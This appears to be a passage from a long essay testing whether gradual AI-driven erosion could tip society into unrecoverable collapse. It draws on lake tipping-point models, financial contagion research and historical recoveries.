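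Not every lake has a threshold. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock divided polluted lakes into reversible ones, which recover as soon as the input falls, hysteretic ones, and irreversible ones, which stay murky however much people cut the input. In the simplified equation with p = 8, the loss rate b determines which kind a lake is. If b is above about 2.03, the lake has only one state at each input level, so it cannot tip. If b is below about 0.69, a murky lake stays murky even with no pollution.

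For a society, b would be the rate at which people repair damage. The fourth premise depends on the second, because a society that repairs damage fast enough has no threshold to cross.

A large enough disturbance can also tip a lake before the input reaches 0.66. *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* uses a much more detailed lake model, which also has separate thresholds for decline and recovery. According to the paper, cutting back the water plants in a clear lake between those thresholds may be enough to turn it murky. People mow the plants to make the lake nicer for boats and swimmers, so even well-meant maintenance can tip a lake.

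### Slower recovery as a warning

As a clear lake approaches its threshold, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, because phosphorus released from the mud replaces more of what the lake loses. Ecologists call this *critical slowing down*. If one unit of time in the model is a year, a small extra dose of phosphorus shrinks by half in about nine months at an input of 0.50, two years at 0.65 and almost six years at 0.659. New disturbances then arrive before the old ones have faded, so the phosphorus level swings more widely and each reading is more like the last. Researchers can look for these signs without knowing where the threshold is.

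Dai, Vorselen and colleagues tested the theory on yeast in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012). They grew many matching populations in the laboratory and mapped the conditions under which these collapsed. Near the threshold, population density fluctuated more and took longer to settle, and the populations were more vulnerable to disturbance. Jeff Gore, whose laboratory did the work, told MIT News that the theory was a reasonable explanation for sudden changes in the wild, but very hard to prove there.

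Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, looked for warning signs in an experiment on a whole lake. Over three years they gradually added top predators to Peter Lake to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in Peter Lake more than a year before its food web finished changing.

In a later experiment, researchers stopped adding nutrients to a lake when the warning signs passed preset limits, and a developing bloom of cyanobacteria reversed. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, a review of research on sudden change. So a warning can come early enough to be useful, at least when the people watching for it are also causing the problem and can stop.

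In both lake experiments, the researchers chose the pressure themselves and knew what to watch, advantages that nobody studying a society has. They also watched very closely, and Carpenter says the method requires intense and continuous monitoring, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*.

Warning signs are less reliable in lakes that nobody has manipulated. Krueger and colleagues report that in five well-documented natural shifts, researchers often found warning signs, sometimes years ahead, but the different signs agreed poorly with one another. Sobkowicz (2026) cautions in *Below the Surface* that such signs have high false-alarm rates and often fail on real data.

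False alarms matter most when real collapses are rare. Suppose 5 out of 100 institutions are close to a threshold, and a test flags 80% of those and 20% of the other 95. It would flag 4 institutions correctly and 19 wrongly, so only about one alarm in six would be right.

Some collapses happen without critical slowing down. Fang and colleagues explain that the theory covers systems whose current state weakens as conditions slowly change. But random shocks can push a system out of a state that has not weakened, and conditions can change too fast for the system to keep up. Rapid change is a particular concern with AI. An institution that could have adapted to a doubling of its workload over twenty years might fail if the doubling took two years, and its recovery times might give no warning.

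Even a correct warning can come too late. Contamin and Ellison (2009) tested six possible indicators on a simulated lake to see which gave people enough time to intervene. They point out that having enough time depends partly on the lake's inertia, or how slowly it responds to changes in management. Parliaments and school systems also respond slowly to change.

Comparing two systems by their recovery speed can also mislead. At an input of 0.53, Nolting and Abbott calculate that the clear lake recovers from a tiny disturbance about 13% faster than the murky one. But when they simulated random variation in the input, the lake spent more time murky. The clear valley has steeper sides near the bottom, so the ball rolls back quickly after a nudge, but the murky valley is about 30% deeper and harder to leave. Similarly, a court that clears small backlogs faster than another may still fail first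 under a large one. There is more reason to worry if a court has become slower at clearing backlogs of the same size.

### How common thresholds are

The lake equation shows how a threshold could arise, but not how often real systems have one. Even the evidence from lakes is disputed. Krueger and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and others in which algae increased linearly with nutrients over periods of several years, with no sign of two alternative states. Other lakes regularly switch back and forth. Their water plants clear the water but help nutrients build up in the mud, until the mud releases the nutrients and the plants decline.

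The Amazon rainforest is another well-known candidate. Moisture from its trees falls again as rain, so losing forest could dry out the forest that remains. But the review finds limited evidence for a single tipping point across the whole Amazon, and direct observations are confined to particular regions. According to the review, sustained pressure can also do severe damage without any sharp threshold. Evidence against the fourth premise would therefore show only that damage to society is more likely to be gradual, not that society is safe.

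Research on how materials break suggests why some systems collapse suddenly and others do not. When a hundred fibres together hold up a weight and one breaks, the others have to carry its share. If each fibre can hold exactly one kilogram, the bundle holds 100 kilograms, and any more breaks them all at once. If their strengths vary widely, the weak ones break first and the strong ones take over their load, so the damage builds up gradually.

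Institutions may behave similarly. If courts, hospitals and newspapers would fail under very different amounts of strain, a society is less likely to lose them all at once. Widespread reliance on the same few AI models could make these institutions fail under more similar amounts of strain. This is a plausible way for AI to create a threshold where there was none, but nobody has measured whether it is happening.

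### Tipping points among people

The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a model much like the bundle of fibres to explain how people copy one another. In his example, 100 people are in a square. One will riot whatever happens, another will join if one person is rioting, another if two are, and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up rioting. If the person who would have joined after seeing one rioter waits for two instead, only the first person riots, even though nobody else in the crowd has changed.

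Averages are a poor guide to how close a society like this is to a breakdown. If a survey found the same average level of trust in two countries, we could not tell which was closer without knowing how people's breaking points vary and who influences whom.

Real social thresholds are hard to find, and they change over time. The phrase "tipping point" comes from research on American neighbourhoods between the 1940s and the 1970s, where white residents left once the share of black residents passed some level. According to Krueger and colleagues, early attempts to find a universal level failed. Later researchers found thresholds that differed from city to city and were associated with racial attitudes, which changed over time. Between 1970 and 2010, tipping came to depend less on those attitudes and more on whether residents could find housing elsewhere.

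Once white residents had left, neighbourhoods rarely changed back. That looks like hysteresis, and it is some of the better evidence that social change can be abrupt and lasting. But the government also enforced segregation, and black families often had less money and fewer places they were allowed to live. A model in which people only react to their neighbours leaves out much of what kept the neighbourhoods segregated.

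Similar models of poverty have proved too simple. Since the 1950s, economists have described poverty as a trap, a stable state like the murky lake. Many took this to mean that poor households need one large push to get out. The review describes randomised trials in which people instead needed specific help, such as healthcare, education or a way to save. Even when the trap is real, then, the model alone is not a reliable guide to the remedy.

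Krueger and colleagues also report criticism that researchers use "tipping point" too freely about society. Part of the problem is that some researchers include gradual changes, while others require a reinforcing feedback, a threshold, and a new state that persists. The accumulative hypothesis needs the stricter definition, and a sudden jump on a graph is not enough to meet it. For example, submissions to arXiv rose very fast, but that alone does not show that arXiv's checking of papers has crossed a threshold or would stay poor if submissions fell.

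### Science under stress

Sobkowicz's September 2026 paper on science is the most direct attempt to apply these ideas to an institution that AI affects. He argues that science could be weakening even while the number of researchers and papers grows. By one disputed measure, the average paper became about 90% less disruptive between 1945 and 2010, meaning less likely to change its field's direction. When researchers repeated 97 psychology studies, only 36 gave a statistically significant result again. Trust in scientists is moderately high across 68 countries, but some groups strongly distrust science. For example, a third of French respondents to a 2019 survey disagreed that vaccines are safe.

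Most of this evidence is older than ChatGPT, so if science has been losing resilience, AI did not start the decline. Sobkowicz treats AI as a new source of pressure, because people may stop consulting experts if a chatbot gives them a plausible answer, and because AI-written papers make it harder to find good work. He says it is still disputed whether AI raises or lowers trust overall.

He borrows one of his two models from ecology and the other from engineers who study how bridges wear out. If a bridge has lost a share w of its load-bearing material, the rest has to carry a stress of

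s/(1 − w)

where s is the stress on an undamaged bridge. A bridge that has lost half its material therefore bears twice the stress, which makes the damage grow faster. If damage grows with the cube of the stress, a bridge that collapses after 100 years still has half its material in year 94. Ordinary traffic then brings it down.

The bridge model illustrates the accumulative hypothesis well, but it assumes that nobody makes repairs, so any constant load eventually causes collapse. Scientists do retract bad papers and repeat doubtful experiments, so the ecological model, in which a system can recover, seems closer to the truth. Sobkowicz regards the models as complementary, but they lead to very different conclusions about whether collapse is coming, and choosing the bridge model would mean assuming the second premise.

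Sobkowicz also adds an opponent who looks for weak points. Lakes and bridges mostly face no such opponent, but people who want to discredit vaccine research can choose the scandal that will do the most damage. A society with determined enemies may therefore be less resilient than a model with random shocks would suggest.

To track the health of science, he proposes measuring four things:

- breakthroughs per researcher
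- the share of research that checks or corrects earlier work
- public trust
- whether capable people can and want to build a career in research

AI complicates the first of these, because AI systems that make discoveries would raise the number of breakthroughs per researcher even if the researchers were losing skill. Retractions are also ambiguous, because more of them could mean more fraud or better detection. Sobkowicz uses them to track how well scientists correct mistakes, but also lists a rising rate as a sign of declining integrity. He notes a similar problem with breakthroughs, which may become rarer simply because a field has matured.

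He has not yet written equations for how the four measures affect one another, and he says early-warning signs for science still have to be developed and tested. He also declines to say whether science is near a tipping point, because the data are too fragmentary. The paper is a good research plan but not evidence that the threshold exists.

### What researchers would have to measure

The models of skill and shared knowledge also contain thresholds, but researchers have not measured the quantities that decide whether those thresholds are real. The lake model would have the same problem if someone applied it to AI today. Before using it, they would have to choose one function, such as a court's ability to reject false citations, and find out:

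- how well the court performs, measured often enough to see it recover from small shocks
- how much pressure AI adds, separately from other causes such as budget cuts
- how quickly the court recovers from shocks of similar size, year after year
- whether poor performance causes further damage, and how abruptly this begins

Whether a system has a threshold can depend on the last of these. In the lake equation, p = 8 makes the mud respond very abruptly. With p = 2 and the same loss rate, the lake has no threshold, and it becomes murky and clears again along the same path. Nobody knows whether a court under strain is more like the first lake or the second, and the difference might not show until it was too late.

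Researchers would also need evidence of two states. They could look for similar courts under the same pressure, some working well and others badly, with few in between. This pattern would suggest two states, but the courts might differ in some way nobody had recorded. A stronger test is to reduce the pressure and see whether performance returns.

The Norwegian colonoscopy trial came close to such a test, and it found no sign of a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors who stopped using AI. But they had used AI for only a limited time, so they may not have crossed a threshold, and a lake that stays below its threshold also recovers. arXiv could provide another test if its limit on submissions reduced their number, but so far submissions have kept rising.

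## Cascades after a shock in finance

The fifth premise is that a shock cascades through a society that has lost its resilience. If weakened systems turn modest shocks into collapses, the evidence should be clearest in finance. Banks keep accounts, and economists have records of banking crises going back to the nineteenth century, whereas nobody can say how close a court is to failing.

### How one bank breaks another

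A bank takes money from depositors and other banks and lends most of it out. Its *capital* is what it owns minus what it owes. Suppose a bank has lent 80 to households and companies and 20 to other banks, and owes 96. Its capital is 4, so a loss of more than 4 would leave it unable to repay everybody. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008) uses these proportions because they roughly match those of real banks.

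If the bank has lent 5 to each of four other banks and one of them fails and repays nothing, the bank loses 5 and fails too. If it had instead lent 2 to each of ten banks, it would lose 2 and survive.

Now suppose that a few years of bad loans and generous dividends wear every bank's capital down to 1.5. The banks still pay everyone on time, so their customers notice nothing. But a loss of 2 is now enough to break any of them, and one default brings down every lender exposed to it. In general, one default breaks a lender with n equal borrowers and capital K if

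20/n > K

The table shows how many borrowers have to default together to use up a lender's capital:

| Lender's capital | 4 borrowers | 10 borrowers | 20 borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Spreading its loans over more borrowers makes a bank with capital of 4 much safer, but a bank with capital of 1 is no safer with twenty borrowers than with four.

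The failures can grow into a cascade if each failing bank brings down more than one other on average, much as an epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one person. With capital of 1.5 and ten lenders to each bank, one failure brings down ten banks, which could bring down up to a hundred more. This threshold explains Gai and Kapadia's finding that the risk can rise extremely fast once capital falls to a critical level.

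In one simulation, 1,000 banks were linked at random, and one bank lost all its loans to households and companies. This was repeated in 1,000 random networks for each average number of links, and a run counted as a crisis if more than 5% of the banks failed. A crisis was most likely, at about 80%, when banks had three or four borrowers on average. When they had more than eight, at most five of the 1,000 runs led to a crisis, but every bank failed in those that did.

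Such total failures can happen because some banks have only two or three borrowers, even though the average is eight. If the shock hits near a group of these banks, they fail together, and the well-diversified banks then face several defaults at once. The shocks were all the same size, so a system that had survived hundreds of them could still collapse at the next. Gai and Kapadia (2010) made the same point about real banks, whose resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 did not reliably indicate how they would fare afterwards.

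Failures can also spread between banks that have never lent to each other. A failed bank sells its assets, which pushes down their price. If another bank holds 80 of the same assets and has capital of 4, a 5% fall in the price wipes out its capital. In one version of Gai and Kapadia's simulations, prices fall by 10% when banks sell a tenth of all such assets. At that rate, the failure of about one bank in twenty wipes out the capital of all the others. If their capital has already fallen to 1.5, fewer than one in fifty is enough.

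Haldane and May (2011), in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, add a third route, in which frightened banks stop lending to one another. A bank that cannot renew its own loans calls in the money it has lent to other banks, which then do the same. Each lender's loss on a loan shrinks as more lenders share it, but asset prices fall further as more banks fail. Haldane and May think falling prices almost certainly matter more than direct losses on loans.

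This may explain why earlier tests were too reassuring. Gai and Kapadia cite simulations from 2003 and 2004 that used data on lending between banks and found limited scope for contagion in the United States and Britain. Both countries had severe banking crises a few years later. Such studies mostly tracked losses on loans between banks after one failed, so they could miss much of what happened when prices fell and lending stopped.

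### Robust to small shocks, fragile to large ones

Lending to more banks protects each lender, but it also exposes more banks to the same failure. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) shows that which effect is larger depends on the size of the shock. After a small shock, the safest system is one in which every bank lends equally to every other. After a large enough shock, that system becomes one of the most fragile, and a system of separate groups of banks with very little lending between groups is more stable.

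An invented example shows how this can happen. Thirty banks each have capital of 4 and lend 20 to other banks. In one country, each bank divides its 20 equally among all the others. In another, the banks form three regions of ten and lend only within their own region. Then a local slump makes some banks fail, all in the same region as far as possible, and they repay nothing:

| Banks the slump breaks | Further failures if all 30 are connected | Further failures with three separate regions |
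|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 24 | 4 |

In the connected country, each failure costs every surviving bank 20/29, or about 0.7. A bank can absorb the 3.4 it loses from five failures, but not the 4.1 it loses from six. Since the survivors all have the same capital and the same losses, they fail together. Two failures do much more damage in the divided country, but that country never loses more than one region.

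Separation works only if the shock is local. If the slump broke two banks in each region, all thirty would fail in the divided country too. Separation also doesn't eliminate the losses. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that when banks are less connected, depositors and other outside creditors of the failed banks bear more of the loss from a large shock.

If capital in the connected country had worn down to 1.5, three bank failures would bring down all the others. The country would still absorb two failures without losing another bank, as it did when capital was 4.

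### What bankers borrowed from ecologists

In May 2006, the year before the financial crisis began, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the National Academy of Sciences held a conference on systemic risk. More than 100 experts from 22 countries attended, including ecologists, physicists and engineers, according to the New York Fed's *New Directions for Understanding Systemic Risk* (2007).

In their *Nature* article *Complex systems*, the ecologists May, Levin and Sugihara (2008) saw common ground between banks and ecosystems in the conditions that let a seemingly stable system fall into a worse state. They thought a minor event, or even a rumour, was more likely to start such a change than an obvious shock like a war, and that recovery is typically much slower than the collapse. They also asked whether the mechanisms that keep a system steady through small fluctuations might make a full-scale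 collapse more likely. The article appeared in February 2008 and mentioned the growing concern over American sub-prime mortgages, which banks had made to people with poor credit.

Robert May had been working on this kind of question since the 1970s. Ecologists then commonly believed that an ecosystem with more links between species was more stable. May studied model ecosystems in which each species would be stable alone but the links between them are random. With many species, the system becomes unstable when

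ma² > 1

Here m is the average number of links per species and a is their average strength. If a is 0.3, a system with 10 links per species is stable because ma² is 0.9, but increasing the number of links to 12 makes it unstable because ma² rises to 1.08.

May and Andrew Haldane, who was in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, later argued that banks can make themselves safer in a way that endangers the whole system. In a simple example, there are two banks and two kinds of asset, and each asset has a 1% chance of losing enough value to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If each bank holds a different asset, each has a 1% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If each bank holds half of both, its chance of failing drops to 0.02% by Haldane and May's formula. But the banks are now identical, so they fail together, and the chance that both fail has doubled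 to 0.02%. With five banks and five assets, the chance that all five banks fail is about 26 times as high if they hold the same mix as if each holds a different asset.

Each bank would choose to diversify because that cuts its own risk from 1% to almost nothing. Haldane and May think something like this happened before 2008, when banks came to hold similar assets, borrow in similar ways and manage risk with similar models.

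They also point out that the comparison has limits. Today's ecosystems have survived a very long evolution, while modern finance is recent. Governments also protect the largest banks, so the result in finance has often been "survival of the fattest rather than the fittest".

Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets* reports that the physicist Neil Johnson objected to basing policy on such simple models without rigorous statistical tests. He compared doing so to scaling up a paper plane to the size of a 747 and flying in it. The economist Thomas Lux replied in the same issue of *Nature* that studying networks was essential to understanding the risk. Both have a point, since the models explain how a system that looks strong could collapse, but a regulator could not use them to choose between 5% and 6% for a bank's capital.

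### The crisis of 2008

Haldane's (2009) account of the crisis in *Rethinking the financial network* closely resembles the accumulative hypothesis. Between 1997 and 2007 the financial system withstood wars, jumps in the oil price and the collapse of internet shares, while becoming more connected and more uniform. Financial links among a sample of 18 countries had grown about sixfold in twenty years. According to Haldane and May, banks' capital as a share of their assets had been falling in Britain and the United States for at least 150 years.

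The trigger was trouble in sub-prime mortgages, which Haldane calls rather modest by global standards. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Traders believed it was party to about $5 trillion of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Nobody knew who would bear the losses, so banks hoarded cash and some markets froze. Net payouts on Lehman's swaps came to only about $5 billion. Over the following months, the International Monetary Fund cut its forecast for world growth in 2009 by more than five percentage points.

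Haldane compares this to the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, which infected about 8,000 people but may have cost up to $100 billion because so many others were afraid. In both cases, people's reactions did far more economic damage than the original event.

The comparison makes Lehman's failure look smaller than it was. It was the largest bankruptcy in American history, and the net payout on the swaps leaves out most of what Lehman's own lenders lost. Haldane was also explaining a crisis that had already happened. If the system had survived, someone could have used the same links between banks to explain how it had shared the losses.

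Still, the 2008 financial crisis is the best real example of the fifth premise. Banks had less capital to absorb losses and had become alike, and the damage spread far beyond sub-prime mortgages. The example is also useful because researchers can check whether other crises followed the same pattern.

### Predicting crises

If crises come from a slow build-up, measuring the build-up should help to predict them. *Credit Booms Gone Bust* (Schularick and Taylor, 2012) examined bank lending in 14 rich countries between 1870 and 2008. In a typical year, a country had just under a 4% chance of entering a financial crisis. When lending over the previous five years had grown one standard deviation faster than average (about seven percentage points a year faster), the chance was about 2.8 percentage points higher, at nearly 7%.

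The model is useful but far from reliable at separating dangerous years from safe ones. If we pick one year in which a crisis began and one in which none did, the model gives the crisis year the higher risk about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This fell to 65% when Schularick and Taylor tested the model on the years after 1983, using only earlier data for each forecast.

Rapid credit growth is a stronger warning of a financial crisis when asset prices are also rising rapidly. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) studied crises around the world since the Second World War. When both credit and asset prices had grown rapidly over three years, in either the business or the household sector, the chance of a crisis within the next three years was 40%, compared with about 7% in normal times.

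Crises are partly predictable. Two in five such booms were followed by a crisis within three years, which is often enough to justify making banks hold more capital. But a government that assumed every such boom would lead to a crisis would usually be wrong.

This evidence supports a slow build-up better than it supports a small shock hitting a weakened system. A credit boom leaves banks with large debts and thin capital, and it also fills their books with loans that people cannot repay. Those bad loans can themselves produce the shock. Schularick and Taylor's figures do not show how much of the extra risk comes from weaker banks and how much from worse loans.

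Stock market crashes fit the theory less well. Guttal and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, looked for slower recovery from small disturbances before major crashes over the previous century. They found none in three American and two European share indices. Prices became more variable before the crashes, but this can also happen when no crash follows. Guttal and colleagues suggest that increasingly strong random shocks caused the crashes, even though the markets may have been far from a tipping point.

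This is consistent with the findings on credit, because a crash in share prices and a banking crisis are different events. American share prices crashed in October 1987 without a collapse of the banks. Slow recovery may also be hard to find in share prices. If prices reliably took weeks to recover from a shock, traders could profit by buying early, and their buying would speed up the recovery.

But the results matter to anyone who hopes to detect a society's decline from general warning signs. In finance, researchers had more success by measuring debt, the particular thing that builds up.

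### AI in finance

AI could make finance more fragile by making banks more alike. In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that a flaw in a widely used AI model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. It also warned that trading systems might take similar positions and then sell at the same time in a crisis. If they did, the fall in prices could hurt banks that had never used AI.

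Dependence on a few suppliers is a separate danger. In 2024, the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published a survey that asked financial firms who supplied their AI models. The top three suppliers made up 44% of those named, up from 18% in 2022. Large hubs help a network survive random failures, but Haldane warns that an attack on a hub can halt the core of the system. A major AI supplier could be such a hub.

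In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The report found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked comparable data. It suggested tracking how essential each supplier is, how concentrated the market is, and how easily a firm could switch. These are the right things to measure, but they measure exposure, not whether AI has already made a crisis more likely.

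Some evidence also suggests that AI might reduce herding. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models take part in a trading experiment that other researchers had run with people. The models relied more on their own information and copied other traders less than people did. However, models instructed to maximise profit could be led to herd when herding was profitable.

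This is reassuring about copying, but AI traders may still act alike. Two traders who use the same model and read the same news may sell at the same moment without either copying the other.

AI could also cause a financial crisis because people have borrowed too much to build it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. The companies building it would raise about half of this from outside, mostly as debt. The Bank warned that a fall in the value of AI companies could then cause losses for lenders as well as shareholders.

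Share prices fell in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American index, dropped 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). Investors worried about how companies would finance AI and whether the spending would pay off, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026) reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

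A fall like this is a shock but not yet a cascade. An investor who bought shares with savings loses money but has no loan on them to repay. If the investor borrowed to buy them, or the company borrowed to build a data centre, the loss can pass to a lender and then to the lender's own creditors. Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (December 2026) that the Nasdaq stood at 24,187 on 4 December. That was about 0.5% below its level a month earlier, so the index had neither recovered nor collapsed. But a share index would be slow to show trouble among lenders, because borrowers can keep paying for months after their plans have failed.

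Applying Greenwood and colleagues' 40% figure to the AI boom would require data on borrowing by businesses as a whole, because their warning depends on credit growing rapidly across a sector. A few companies could borrow enormous sums while most others borrowed less.

A crisis of this kind would also be poor evidence for the accumulative hypothesis. Investment in railways and housing has led to financial crises too, and the damage came from debt rather than from any effect of railways or houses on people's judgement or skills. An AI bust could matter more as a trigger if it hit a society that AI had already weakened in other ways.

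### From banks to other institutions

Bank regulators have tools that don't exist for society as a whole. Capital rules set how large a loss each bank must be able to absorb. In a stress test, a central bank assumes a recession with falling house prices and rising unemployment, and calculates how much capital each bank would have left.

Even these tests can miss a cascade if they treat each bank separately. Suppose a recession makes the bank in the first example lose 3% of its 80 in loans to households and companies. It loses 2.4 and has 1.6 of capital left, so it passes. If every bank passes in the same way, the regulator might conclude that the system is safe. But a bank with ten borrowers would lose 2 if one of them defaulted, which is more than its remaining capital, so a single fraud during that recession could bring down much of the system.

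Haldane and May therefore want regulators to set each bank's capital according to the harm its failure would do to others. They compare the largest banks to super-spreaders in an epidemic, who are the most important people to vaccinate. They also want banks to build up capital during booms, when it is easiest.

It is hard to measure how close a court or hospital is to failure, because trust and competence have no agreed unit. On paper, a bank with capital of 4 is twice as far from failure as one with capital of 2, but nobody can make that comparison between two newspapers. The social stress tests that Vredenburgh hopes for would be harder to design than bank stress tests, because bank regulators began with accounts that banks already kept.

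Some partial tests are possible. A hospital could switch off its AI tools for a day, with extra staff on hand, and record which tasks became slower or less accurate. A city could run the same test on its hospitals, ambulance service and water company at once, to see whether they were counting on the same emergency staff. These tests would measure how well the services cope without AI, but not how much the public trusts them.

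The financial models may also exaggerate how easily institutions outside finance would fail together. In Gai and Kapadia's main model, a bank repays everybody until its assets fall below what it owes, and then it repays other banks nothing. This sudden change helps drive the cascade. A court that loses a tenth of its experienced clerks would keep issuing rulings, though more slowly and with more mistakes, and the people who depend on it would have time to adjust.

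Acemoglu and colleagues note that this difference can change the result. They cite earlier work on ordinary companies that supply one another, where harm spreads in proportion to its size and no company suddenly defaults. In those networks, the risk of a large downturn depends on how unequal the connections are, not how dense they are, so a supplier that everyone uses is still a danger. If most institutions are more like these companies than like banks, adding links between them matters less than relying on the same few AI models.

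Trust might collapse the way a bank does in a run. People withdraw their money when they expect others to do so, even from a bank that could have repaid them all. Citizens might likewise stop following emergency instructions because they expect their neighbours to ignore them. That could happen within days, but we cannot use the financial models to estimate how likely it is.

Two of Haldane and May's remedies do not require a unit of trust. One is *diversity*, which would mean that hospitals in the same city do not all depend on the same AI model. The other is *modularity*, which means building a system in sections so that one can fail without the rest. Both cost money in ordinary years, since it is usually cheaper to buy one system for everybody. The three-region example also shows that separation can make small shocks worse.

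The hardest tool to copy is the *lender of last resort*, a central bank that lends to banks when nobody else will. It can create the money it lends, so it can help many banks in a single day. Schularick and Taylor found that central banks responded much more forcefully to crises after 1945 than before, and the money supply no longer collapsed. Even so, economic output fell a cumulative 7.9% relative to its trend after a post-war crisis. Schularick and Taylor suggest that these rescues may have prevented even larger losses, but also ask how far the prospect of rescue encouraged banks to take on more debt.

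No institution could lend skill or trust on that scale. A country could borrow some doctors and engineers from neighbours that had any to spare, but it would have to train most of the people it needed years before the emergency.

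## From a severe crisis to one without recovery

The sixth premise is that people could never recover from the collapse at the end of the accumulative story, which would make the catastrophe existential. Most of the historical evidence is against this premise. For example, the world economy grew again after the crisis of 2008.

### Collapses people survived

Historians and archaeologists use "collapse" for something much milder than the end of humanity. Roman's *Theories and Models* gives Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established complexity. By this definition, an empire can collapse when its armies, tax collectors and trade routes disappear, even if most of its farmers keep farming. *The people's history of collapse*, an essay on a book by Luke Kemp, argues that we think of collapse as uniquely bad because we rely on accounts by the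 rich. But some ordinary people suffered too. A region that grew one crop for the rest of an empire and bought everything else was in serious trouble once long-distance trade stopped.

Most people now live somewhere like that region. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a breakdown in power and food supplies would quickly make cities uninhabitable. A modern collapse could therefore kill a much larger share of the population than the fall of an empire did.

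Still, people have recovered from enormous losses. The Black Death killed between a quarter and half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and the population returned to its earlier size about two centuries later. Hiroshima regained its population roughly ten years after the atomic bomb. The city of Rome did not pass its ancient peak population until the 1930s, but by then Europe was far richer and more populous than the Roman Empire had ever been.

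Outsiders made a large difference to what happened after these disasters. Hiroshima could get help from the rest of Japan. In the Americas, diseases that Europeans brought killed about 90% of the indigenous population, by an estimate ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, and colonisers then took most of the survivors' land. If the whole world collapsed at once, there would be no outsiders to help or conquer the survivors.

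### Whether connection prevents recovery

Kasirzadeh accepts that past collapses were not existential, but replies that no past civilisation belonged to a world as tightly connected as today's. Her example is Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can reach the whole world, but the world recovered, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent.

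The same connections also helped the response. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and companies on other continents began designing vaccines within days. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) observes that the pandemic exposed weaknesses in global institutions but also spurred innovation in vaccines.

Connections between regions, like diversification by banks, can make each region safer while making a total collapse more likely. Suppose there are ten regions, each with a 20% chance of collapsing this century. If they are independent, the chance that all ten collapse is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose that trade and aid cut each region's chance to 2%, but the regions depend on one another so heavily that either all of them collapse or none do. The chance of a total collapse is then also 2%, about 200,000 times as high as before.

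The real world is somewhere between these extremes, and nobody knows where. But the strongest version of Kasirzadeh's reply is that connection threatens recovery mainly by making it less likely that any region will still be functioning, since a functioning region can help the others rebuild.

### How long rebuilding could take

Jehn (2024) has roughly estimated how long it would take to get from hunting and gathering back to an industrial society, using the typical pace of past development:

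| Stage | Rough time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to farming | 2,000 years | Radiocarbon dates and the archaeology of early farming |
| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial society | 2,500 years | Histories of 23 regions |
| Pre-industrial to industrial society | 500 years | The share of workers in farming |

The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Outside help can greatly shorten the last stage. China cut farming's share of its workforce from about 80% to 25% in 50 years because it could use technology that other countries had already developed. After a worldwide collapse, no country could provide such help.

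But most survivors would not have to start from hunting and gathering. They would have books, tools and ruined cities full of refined metal. Jehn thinks people would probably get back to a pre-industrial level within a few thousand years, but is much less sure that they would industrialise again. Industrialisation arguably began independently only once, in Britain, and we have since burned most of the coal that was easy to reach.

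A slow recovery would also leave people exposed to other disasters for longer. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long humans and their ancestors have survived, that the chance of natural hazards causing our extinction in any year is less than 1 in 870,000. Over 5,000 years that adds up to less than 0.6%. The estimate may be too low for survivors living in a ruined environment, but it suggests that natural disasters would probably not wipe them out while they rebuilt.

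One of Jehn's sources fits poorly with the accumulative hypothesis. Riris and colleagues combined 16 sets of radiocarbon dates covering the last 30,000 years to track population size, assuming that larger populations leave more datable remains. Populations usually took between 100 and 500 years to recover from a decline, and those that had declined more often tended to recover faster. If repeated shocks generally wore societies down, we would expect those populations to recover more slowly.

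People may have learned from each decline how to get through the next one. Or the most fragile populations may have died out early, so that only the sturdier ones went through repeated declines. Jehn draws a gloomier lesson for today, that a civilisation with little experience of such collapses might recover slowly.

A disaster can leave people better prepared, as when a famine teaches them to store grain, but relying on AI could make them forget how to do things for themselves. Survivors of a collapse would need to farm, repair machines and treat infections without AI, so lost skill is the most plausible way for today's harms to make a collapse harder to reverse. However, the evidence that AI reduces skill comes from tasks such as solving mathematics problems and performing colonoscopies, not from the skills survivors would need most urgently.

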